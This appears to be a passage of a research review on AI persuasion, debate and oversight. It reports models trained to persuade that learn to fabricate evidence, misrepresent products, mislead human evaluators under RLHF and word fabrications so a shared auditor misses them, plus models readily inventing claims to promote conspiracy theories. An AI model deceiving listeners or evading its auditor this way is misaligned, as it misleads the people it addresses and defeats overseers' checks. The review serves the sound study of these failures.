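If models fabricate partly because they don't notice they are doing it, teaching them to notice should help. Wei and colleagues therefore added a second training task, in which the prosecutor had to say whether a statement about the case was true. The statements were real evidence, paraphrased evidence, evidence with one detail changed, and the models' own fabrications. The paraphrased and altered evidence kept the models from relying on clues such as length.

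The prosecutors became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, yet they used nearly as many misaligned strategies as before. The extra task rewarded them for answering a question correctly, while the main reward still reinforced convictions won with invented evidence. Nothing in training connected the answer to what the prosecutor said next. Similarly, a doctor model could learn to pass a quiz on side effects and still tell patients there are none, if that gets them to take the tablet.

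Penalties, by contrast, greatly reduced misconduct without making the models much better at detecting fabrication. A prosecutor can avoid inventing evidence by sticking closely to the list, even if it is bad at judging someone else's claims.

### One model as juror, auditor and source of the penalty

The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, audited the conversations and supplied the verdicts on which the penalty was based. If a prosecutor learned to word its fabrications so that this model missed them, it would avoid the penalty, and the audit would show that the prosecutor's conduct had improved.

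The researchers had doctoral students review the auditor's verdicts on 30 conversations. The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts, and agreement was still substantial after adjusting for chance. Some of these conversations came from penalized prosecutors, so the apparent improvement is unlikely to be due only to prosecutors evading the auditor. But the students saw the auditor's verdicts before giving their own, which tends to increase agreement. None of the 30 conversations came from prosecutors trained on belief shift alone, which produced the six fabrications per game.

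Other checks support the main pattern. The remedies ranked similarly when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 prosecutor behaved like the smaller ones. Nobody has published the same experiment with a leading model or human jurors.

### Winning customers, voters and followers

A reward can have this effect even if it isn't based on belief change. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a text, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the model learned to imitate the winner. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. Both models already had instructions to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the news article.

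The next table gives results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, minus the 50% expected if the two were equally good. The other columns show the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| Task and problem | Qwen: gain | Qwen: flagged | Llama: gain | Llama: flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales: misrepresentation | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
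| Elections: invented figures | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: invented figures | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Misconduct usually rose, but mostly by small amounts from a low level. The paper's summary emphasizes relative increases, such as 189% more disinformation on social media, where the rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, though these figures come from different training methods. Invented figures became less common in Llama's social media posts.

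The results also depended on the audience. The simulated people had short biographies, and some were film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with details such as age and income, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaigns still increased, but invented figures in campaign statements did not increase on average.

This is mild compared with the courtroom. One likely reason is that these models sent a single message and were never told what would have changed the audience's mind, so they had no specific gap to fill with invented facts. They also learned by imitating their own winning texts rather than through reinforcement learning.

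The sales training did work on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons. The statistical test treated the comparisons as independent, although they came from only 38 people judging 49 pairs, so the result is less certain than it looks.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found a similar effect when the reward was money. In its setup, a buyer and a seller exchange messages and price offers. Each has a private limit and earns the difference between that limit and the final price. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own profit got it better deals but made it less honest about its limit, according to a judge model that could see both limits. When the buyer and seller trained together, the seller became aggressive and they didn't settle on fair deals. Their combined profit was lower than that of untrained models.

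### Customers who never walk away

Training can also reward pressure because simulated listeners tolerate it. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, Chen gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the customer's next reply. Another model then classified the real and simulated replies.

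The simulated customers closely matched real customers who bought. But among those who didn't buy, 25.1% of real replies showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were still weighing the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. Simulated customers tended to ask about the price where real ones said "not now".

Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient made it more resistant on average, but it often became too reluctant when playing customers who would buy. Chen didn't train a seller on these simulated customers. If someone did, the seller would probably learn that pushing is safer than it is, because it would seldom meet a customer who leaves.

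### Rewarding accurate beliefs

An auditor that checks for a list of forbidden tactics will miss any deception that isn't on the list. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead measured whether the conversation left the listener's beliefs further from the truth. Wei and colleagues later reused their house-selling and nutrition tasks.

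The measure, belief misalignment, adds up how far the listener's beliefs are from the facts, before and after the conversation:

belief misalignment = (error after − error before) ÷ number of the persuader's messages.

Suppose a house is small and quiet, with a yard but no garage or basement. A buyer who thinks each of the five features is 50% likely starts with an error of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If the seller calls the house spacious and the buyer becomes 90% sure that it is big, the error on that feature rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The total error rises by 0.4 to 2.9, so the misalignment over two messages is 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2.

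Of the five measures the researchers compared, this one agreed best with human ratings of how deceptive a conversation was, with a correlation of 0.79. However, it lets a true statement offset a lie. If the seller lies about the size of the house but also truthfully convinces the buyer that it is quiet, the error on noise falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the total returns to 2.5.

The researchers tried several remedies on the house seller, with belief misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

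| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, ordinary instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Gemma, 27 billion weights, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama, 70 billion weights, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Small Llama after imitating filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
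| Small Llama after reinforcement learning against deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning reduced deception most, by 78% compared with the instruction-tuned version. Abdulhai and colleagues write that it did not significantly sacrifice performance, but the task reward was about a quarter lower. The final test also used the same measure that the model had trained on, so the result could reflect the kind of loophole described above.

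Imitating filtered conversations reduced deception by less but did not lower task reward. This seems to conflict with the courtroom results, where clean examples had little lasting effect. The results probably differ because the prosecutors then trained for another 100 steps on belief shift alone, while the house seller was not later rewarded for persuading buyers. Clean examples may therefore be enough if the developer does not go on to reward persuasion.

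### Telling a model to be truthful

Instructions worked much better in an experiment with people, where the model had not been trained to persuade. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for or against it.

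| Version of GPT-4o | Points moved towards the theory | Points moved away from it | False claims when arguing for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

The truth instruction made the model almost two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and had no clear effect on how well it argued against them. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model stopped promoting the theory, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. When it kept to its task, it had 64% of the standard model's effect.

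GPT-4o could follow this instruction because it had no competing incentive. The prosecutors had a similar instruction, but they were rewarded for ignoring it. Their models were also much smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

Newer models differed widely when Costello and colleagues gave them explicit permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Claude had the largest effect of the three, although only 41% of its claims were false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. So how readily a model misleads depends on how developers train it, and, as in the political experiments, more lying didn't necessarily mean more persuasion.

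False beliefs were also easy to correct straight away. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level.

Even with the truth instruction, the model moved people 4.6 points towards theories that were nearly all false. It did this largely by picking accurate but suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A penalty for fabrication wouldn't catch this, because accurate statements pass a fact check. Measuring belief misalignment could catch it, since that tracks what the listener ends up believing, but the developer would have to know the truth about every belief that matters. That is feasible for a house with five features and much harder for a political argument.

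## Debate among models as a source of better answers and training data

In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question and read each other's reasoning. They can check that reasoning, whereas the juror in the courtroom experiment had no way to check the prosecutor's evidence. None of the models gains anything by persuading the others. Developers use the method to get better answers, and some then train models on the debates.

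Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, using copies of ChatGPT. Each copy first answers alone. The software then shows each copy the others' answers and working and prompts it for an updated response. It can repeat this for several rounds before taking a majority vote. In this invented debate, three copies calculate 12 + 15 × 21 − 3 × 27. The correct answer is 246.

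| Copy | First answer | After reading the others | Second answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 486, because it added 12 and 15 before multiplying | Sees that the other two multiplied first | 246 |
| B | 246 | Checks its working and keeps its answer | 246 |
| C | 236, because it took 15 × 21 to be 305 | Sees 315 in B's working and multiplies again | 246 |

A vote on the first answers would have been a three-way tie, but the second answers are unanimous. B could instead have given up the right answer to agree with A or C.

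Du and colleagues mostly used three copies and two rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on sums like this one, GSM8K (school word problems), and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions).

| Task | One copy | Majority vote | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | Not reported | 71.1 |

The copies tended to agree with each other readily, and prompts that made them slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers. In some debates, every copy started with a wrong answer but they still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have produced.

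Many variants have followed. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reports that 46.4% of the systems it covers choose the final answer by majority vote, while 13.4% have a judge weigh the arguments. So in nearly half of these systems, some or all of the improvement could come from the vote rather than the discussion.

### Discussion or just more answers?

The 2023 experiment gave debate an advantage over voting. The vote used three answers, while the debate produced at least six and so used more computation. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount.

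In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks. They compared the average percentage of correct answers from a vote on the first answers with the averages from nine versions of debate. Voting did well even though it used less computation.

| Model | One copy | Best version of debate | Vote on the first answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
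| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

Qwen's result depends heavily on the arithmetic benchmark, where voting got 99% of the questions right and the best version of debate got 76%. Without arithmetic, the two methods tie at about 73%. With Llama, voting keeps a lead of about two points. In a smaller test with three copies of GPT-4, the methods always differed by less than two points.

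Choi and colleagues also found that the result can depend on how a program extracts the final answer from a model's text. With the program from the 2023 experiment, debate beat voting on GSM8K, 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the copies to put their final answers in a fixed format, voting won, 94.0% to 88.7%. Part of debate's original advantage may therefore have come from answers that were easier for the program to read.

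In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran a larger test with 23 open models. They compared a three-round debate among three copies of the same model to a vote on nine independent answers, so each method generated nine answers. CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Task | One copy | Debate | Vote on nine answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
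| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

The only statistically clear difference is on CommonsenseQA, where voting did better. Debate also required processing 3.4 times as much text, because each copy has to reread the others' answers in every round. In a separate test of the number of rounds, almost all the benefit came from the first exchange.

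Ferreira and colleagues tested debate between different models, which is often suggested because different models make different mistakes. Their 80 teams of three models scored one percentage point lower than a vote on nine answers from the same three models. Mixing models did help, but voting was enough to get all of the benefit.

Technical faults can also make debate look worse than it is. In some runs, the transcripts grew too long for the software, and the models returned empty answers that counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points before Ferreira and colleagues fixed this problem, and the two were level afterwards.

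Debate also showed little or no advantage in other recent tests. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared three discussion methods with voting that used the same amount of compute, and none beat the vote on any of six benchmarks. They also had four copies of a stronger model, Qwen3.8 with 27 billion weights, debate difficult science questions. The debate was right 89.9% of the time, which wasn't a confirmed improvement over a single copy.

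### Why discussion might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They represent a copy's belief as points spread over the possible answers. Suppose three identical copies each have 7 points on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one. Each picks an answer at random in proportion to its points, so it is right 70% of the time. It then reads all three answers, including its own, and adds one point to an answer for each copy that gave it.

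On average 2.1 of the three answers are right, so a copy's expected belief in the right answer after the exchange is

(7 + 2.1) ÷ (10 + 3) = 9.1 ÷ 13 = 0.70,

exactly what it was before. In a lucky debate all three answers are right and the belief rises to 10 ÷ 13, or 77%. In an unlucky one all three are wrong and it falls to 7 ÷ 13, or 54%. Mathematicians call a process like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, a martingale.

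The proof requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads. This holds if the copies are identical and all read each other, but it can fail if each copy reads only some of the others. The model also assumes that a copy counts answers without judging the reasoning behind them. This is a strong assumption, because debate is meant to let copies judge each other's reasoning. Copy C, for example, corrected its multiplication because it could check B's working. If right answers are more convincing than wrong ones, debate should raise accuracy.

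The evidence that debate leaves average accuracy unchanged is mixed. In Choi and colleagues' debates, the copies' average accuracy usually changed little between the first round and the fifth, though Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. On arithmetic, a single Qwen model scored 81% on its own, but the copies averaged only 54% in the first round of debate. Reading the others' answers may have lowered their accuracy, which the theory doesn't predict. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, by contrast, copies switched from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Debate therefore improved the average copy's accuracy, but voting on independent answers improved the result by about as much.

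### How much a vote can add

Suppose three copies answer independently and each is right 70% of the time. The vote succeeds if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

Voting alone raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. In the points model above, if the copies answer again after the exchange, a vote on their new answers is right 78.0% of the time. The exchange makes the vote slightly worse because the copies have influenced each other and are more likely to be wrong together.

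If each copy is right only 40% of the time, and those that are wrong all give the same wrong answer, voting makes things worse:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352.

This can happen on a yes-or-no question, or when a question has a tempting wrong answer. If wrong copies never give the same answer, as is more likely with long sums, two of them can't outvote a right one. With ties broken at random, accuracy rises from 40% to 49.6%. More generally, Choi and colleagues prove that a vote among enough independent copies will almost certainly be right as long as the right answer is the most likely one, even if its probability is well below 50%.

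Real copies share the same training and often make the same mistakes, so they aren't fully independent. If all three always gave the same answer, voting would leave accuracy at 70%. This is one reason adding more copies soon stops helping.

### When the exchange does help

Another theory (Hu and colleagues, 2025) predicts that debate can beat voting. It assumes that at least one first answer fits the truth better than any alternative, and that the other copies give it more weight for that reason. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theories describe different situations. In their system, one model answers alone and consults another only if the probabilities of its own words suggest low confidence. This takes about 1.3 times as much computation as a single answer, much less than a full debate. The system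 still relies on the second model having useful information.

Discussion has a clearer advantage when the copies have different information. Suppose one copy has seen a patient's blood test, another the list of medicines, and a third the family history. They need to put these facts together, and a vote can't do that. He and colleagues tested this with HiddenBench, a set of decisions in which four copies each get some private facts, while the facts given to all four point to the wrong choice.

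| Method | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Debate, two rounds | 68.8% |
| Debate, three rounds, with a hint that the facts are split | 84.1% |
| Each copy passes on its private facts | 95.9% |
| One copy that knows every fact, at equal cost | 94.2% |

With the resources used to pass on the facts, a developer could instead run about six copies separately, each with only its own share of the facts. Even a perfect judge choosing among their answers would be right only about 65% of the time, less often than the group, because in the other cases every copy would be wrong.

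Ordinary debate did much worse than passing on facts because the copies mostly exchanged conclusions based on partial information and adopted each other's. Arguments attached to the facts could mislead even a copy that had read every fact. A developer who wants models to pool what they know should have them share the evidence first and argue later, if at all.

### Separate copies, separate training data

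Du and colleagues suggested in 2023 that debates could provide training data. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. It treated the majority answer at the end of each debate as correct, so it needed no answer key.

The simplest approach is to collect every response that matches the majority answer and fine-tune one model on all of them. But these responses tend to be similar, and after repeated rounds of training the model produces a narrow range of solutions, so debate among its copies adds little.

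Subramaniam and colleagues instead started with six copies of one model and trained each on different data. Three are generators, which write the first answers. The other three are critics, which read the answers and write improved ones. One round of training works like this:

1. The copies debate 500 questions, and a vote on the last answers sets the label for each question.
2. Each generator learns to imitate its own first answers that matched the label.
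3. Each critic learns from its own line of the debate when that line ended on the label. The developers mix examples in which the first answer was wrong with examples in which it was already right, so the critic learns both to correct mistakes and to leave good answers alone.
4. The trained copies debate again to produce the data for the next round.

In the debate about the sum, the label is 246, so B's first answer would become training data for B's generator. A's and C's lines would train their critics to correct a mistake, and B's line would train its critic to keep a right answer. Because each copy trains only on its own text, one can keep solving problems by algebra while another works through cases.

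The next table gives the results after one round of training on the three easier levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The two trained versions also debated during the test.

| Model | One untrained copy | Untrained debate | One model trained | Separate copies trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 55.7% | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| Phi-3 | 45.6% | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 18.2% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
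| Llama 3 8B | 46.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 57.4% |

Training separate copies added two to five points over training a single model. Each result has a standard error of about two points, so no single gain is very convincing, but all four are positive. Training the critics mattered a lot. When the researchers trained only the generators, GPT-3.5 scored 50.8%, worse than in a debate without any training.

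The difference grew with more rounds. Over five rounds, Phi-3 rose from 58.8% to 66.0% and Mistral from 22.5% to 28.2%. The single-model version stopped improving after the first round and then got worse. Its responses also became much more alike, while the separate copies' responses stayed varied.

To get this variety, the developer has to train, store and run six models instead of one. The researchers suggest reducing this burden by sharing some weights among the copies, or by training a single model to reproduce the result of the whole debate. They didn't test whether one model could have done as well by using the same computation to generate more answers.

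### Learning from agreement and disagreement

Subramaniam and colleagues trained only on responses that agreed with the majority. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, first released in September 2025, also learned from those that disagreed. Three copies debate for two rounds, and the majority answer sorts their final responses into supporters and dissenters. The researchers compared four ways to train one model on the result:

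- **Imitation:** the model learns to reproduce the supporters' responses.
- **GRPO:** the model writes new answers and gets a reward of 1 for each that matches the majority and 0 for the rest.
- **DPO:** each training pair has a supporter's response as the better one and a dissenter's as the worse.
- **KTO:** the model learns the same preference from unpaired responses, which is useful when dissenters are rare.

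They trained four models with 2 to 8 billion weights on three sets of mathematics questions, MATH, GSM8K and MathQA. They normally used 1,500 questions from each set for training and 500 others for testing. These are the results on MATH for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | One copy | Three copies after debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.9% | 32.8% |
| Imitation | 23.2% | 34.1% |
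| GRPO | 29.7% | 45.9% |
| KTO | 39.4% | 53.9% |
| DPO | 46.0% | 59.7% |

Imitation barely helped here, and on GSM8K it lowered accuracy after debate from 74.0% to 66.3%. Learning from disagreement worked much better. KTO and DPO worked best for most models, although GRPO was often best for Phi-4B.

To test whether reading each other's answers matters, the researchers trained some models with their peers' answers in the prompt and others without. On GSM8K, including those answers raised the average copy's accuracy after a debate by about three points in all three models tested, but raised accuracy before the debate by only one or two points. So the models had learned something about using other models' reasoning as well as about mathematics.

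Labels from debates also produced better models than labels from a vote on the first answers. With DPO, training on the debates raised a single copy's accuracy on MATH by 7 to 17 points, depending on the model, while training on the vote raised it by 0 to 4. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that debate is no better than voting, because the debate version also included peers' answers in the training prompts and took its labels from six responses per question instead of three. A fair test would compare debate with a vote on six independent answers.

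The models were limited to 256 word fragments per answer, and some of the improvement came from learning to finish within that limit. Qwen-2B, the smallest model, initially scored 0.5% on GPQA, a set of four-choice science questions on which random guessing would score 25%. Training on mathematics raised its score by 16.3 points, which Samanta and colleagues present as generalization to a new subject. But the resulting 16.8% is still worse than guessing, so the model probably learned to state an answer more often and learned little about science. However, the researchers report that their models kept an advantage when they removed the limit.

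### When the majority is wrong

In Samanta and colleagues' experiments, training on the majority's answers worked about as well as training on the correct ones. But the majority was right often enough for training to help, and the voting example shows why we can't assume this will always be true.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a set and a 40% chance for each question in the other half, and that all its wrong answers to a given question are the same. In each cycle, three copies of the model vote, and training makes the model exactly as accurate as the vote. This is an extreme simplification, but it shows that using the vote as the training label rewards agreement with the majority, even when the majority is wrong.

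| Training cycles | Easier half | Harder half | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 28.4% | 58.2% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 19.7% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 10.1% | 54.8% |

The average rises for two cycles, then falls below its starting level. Meanwhile the copies agree with each other more and more, so a developer who can see only their agreement would think training was going well.

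Something similar happens in practice. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that training on majority votes can help at first and then collapse. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case. A small Qwen model trained on its own majority answers to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and nearly all of those answers were wrong. The share of attempts that gave the most common answer approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

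Discussion doesn't remove this danger, because the models can all agree on a wrong answer, which then becomes the label. Developers most want improvement on hard questions, but *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. It proposes verifying the answers, which for the sum would take only a calculator, and giving verified ones more weight in the vote.

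He and colleagues had four copies of a Qwen model with 9 billion weights write plans for rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked each plan and rejected any that failed, even if every copy agreed on it. The copies trained on the accepted plans and tried again. After four generations, the group's success rate had risen from 61% to 95%. Some of this gain may reflect shorter reasoning, since fewer attempts ran out of space in later generations.

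## Debate before a judge: whether persuasiveness tracks truth

In the courtroom experiment, nobody could object when the prosecutor invented a surveillance video. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models against an opponent that can challenge their claims. Unlike models in a cooperative multi-agent debate, each debater gains only by persuading a judge, who may know much less than either debater.

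Debate is meant to train models on questions that their supervisors can't answer alone. Two models see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which model said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so it suits self-play. After training, users need only the opening answer.

Suppose two models debate where a traveller should go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument instead of covering everything about Alaska and Bali.

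The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both models is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and self-play should move them towards that strategy. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

### Why a lie can be hard to defend

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count all the primes. A liar claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. At each step, the liar has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the opponent picks a half whose count is wrong.

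| Range in dispute | True count | Liar's count | How the liar splits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 | 4 up to 8, and 3 from 9 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 | 2 up to 12, and 1 from 13 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 up to 10, and 1 from 11 |
| 9 to 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 is prime and 10 isn't |

The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, so the liar loses. Splitting the count differently wouldn't help the liar, because when a total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false. An honest player with a true total can give true counts for both halves every time. A dispute about a billion numbers would take only about 30 splits.

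In symbols, let H(q, x) = 1 mean that the judge accepts statement x about question q. A lone speaker needs only one statement that works:

there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1.

In a debate, the statement also has to survive every reply y:

there is an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly and have enough rounds, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

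### How the assumption can fail

The honest player in the prime-number game knows which half is false, but in a real dispute it may know that a conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the faulty step in a long argument. Researchers call such arguments obfuscated, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) suggests watching for them as debates move to harder questions. The original theory also gave the honest player unrealistic computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents new rules under which an honest player can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the liar has exponentially more.

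The judge also needs evidence that nobody can fake. Two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. Finally, the judge has to recognize a good refutation. A judge who believes that all odd numbers are prime would accept the liar's claim that 9 is prime. People also often judge arguments by whether they already agree with the conclusion.

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, could see only six pixels. It identified 59.4% of digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. But neither player could lie about a pixel, and the liar had to name one wrong digit at the start. When the liar could change its answer, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%.

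### Tests with a hidden story

Several tests of debate in ordinary language have used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about short stories. In two early experiments, people debated for one or two turns, and the debates didn't significantly help the judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with models as debaters. The debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't, but software marked which of their quotations were genuine. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

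| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the speakers more persuasive by having them draft up to 16 arguments and letting another model pick the most convincing. The selection used no information about which answer was right. The judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did.

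They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If a model has the rating E_true when it defends the right answer and E_false when it defends the wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_false − E_true) ÷ 400)).

When the two debaters have equal ratings, the one arguing for the truth is expected to win 50% of debates. This rises to 64% with a 100-point lead and 76% with a 200-point lead. Making both debaters more persuasive therefore helps the judge only if it increases that lead, as it did in this experiment.

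The quotation checker probably matters a lot. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, much as the prosecutors made up evidence. Their models had also already learned to be fairly honest. Picking the best of 16 drafts puts much weaker pressure on a model than reinforcement learning does.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches, the software continued the debate from each, and the judge's final confidence in the model's answer served as the reward. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, because the ordinary version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

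Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. It also made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate, although the reward did not favour accuracy. Training a consultant raised the share of cases it won from 36% to 50% but did not make the judge more accurate.

The researchers also tried two formats between consultancy and debate:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
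| --- | --- |
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposed consultants, scored separately | 72% |
| Two opposed consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for seven of the nine points. The consultants never saw each other's arguments, so at most two points came from refutation. Debates in which each side gave one speech and could not reply worked as well as longer ones. The experiment therefore supports debate, but it gives little support to the idea that lies lose because opponents refute them. A simpler explanation is that the story contains better quotations for the right answer.

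After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before, while the consultant quoted less and mostly repeated itself. The debaters' win rates with the training judge were also strongly correlated with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o (0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants). So the consultants seem to have learned more of the training judge's quirks than the debaters did, which is the usual risk of training against a frozen partner.

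### One speaker or two

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows that a model with no opponent can learn to persuade its evaluators even when it is wrong. The model was trained on question answering and programming tasks with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers, correctness rose but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On question answering, this was partly because the model's explanations were unconvincing and left people unsure.

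A made-up scoring rule shows why an opponent might help. Suppose a judge scores each argument by adding the strength of its evidence to the polish of its writing, and the evidence is worth 6 points for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one.

| Polish | Right answer | Wrong answer | Lone speaker needs more than 7 | Debate: higher score wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 for both | 8 | 6 | Only the right answer passes | Right answer |
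| 5 for both | 11 | 9 | Both pass | Right answer |
| 2 for right, 5 for wrong | 8 | 9 | Both pass | Wrong answer |

A lone speaker can always gain by adding polish. In a debate between equally polished speakers, only the evidence separates the two sides. An opponent can also bring up facts that a lone speaker would leave out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many mistakes in human consultancies happened when the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

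The last row is the weak point. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested something like it in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and choose the culprit. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: longer speeches, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

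The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one model judge, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out that its rival was using empty jargon. The result shows that an unanswered trick works on people in a debate. An opponent trained to expose tricks might do better.

### When the judge can see the evidence

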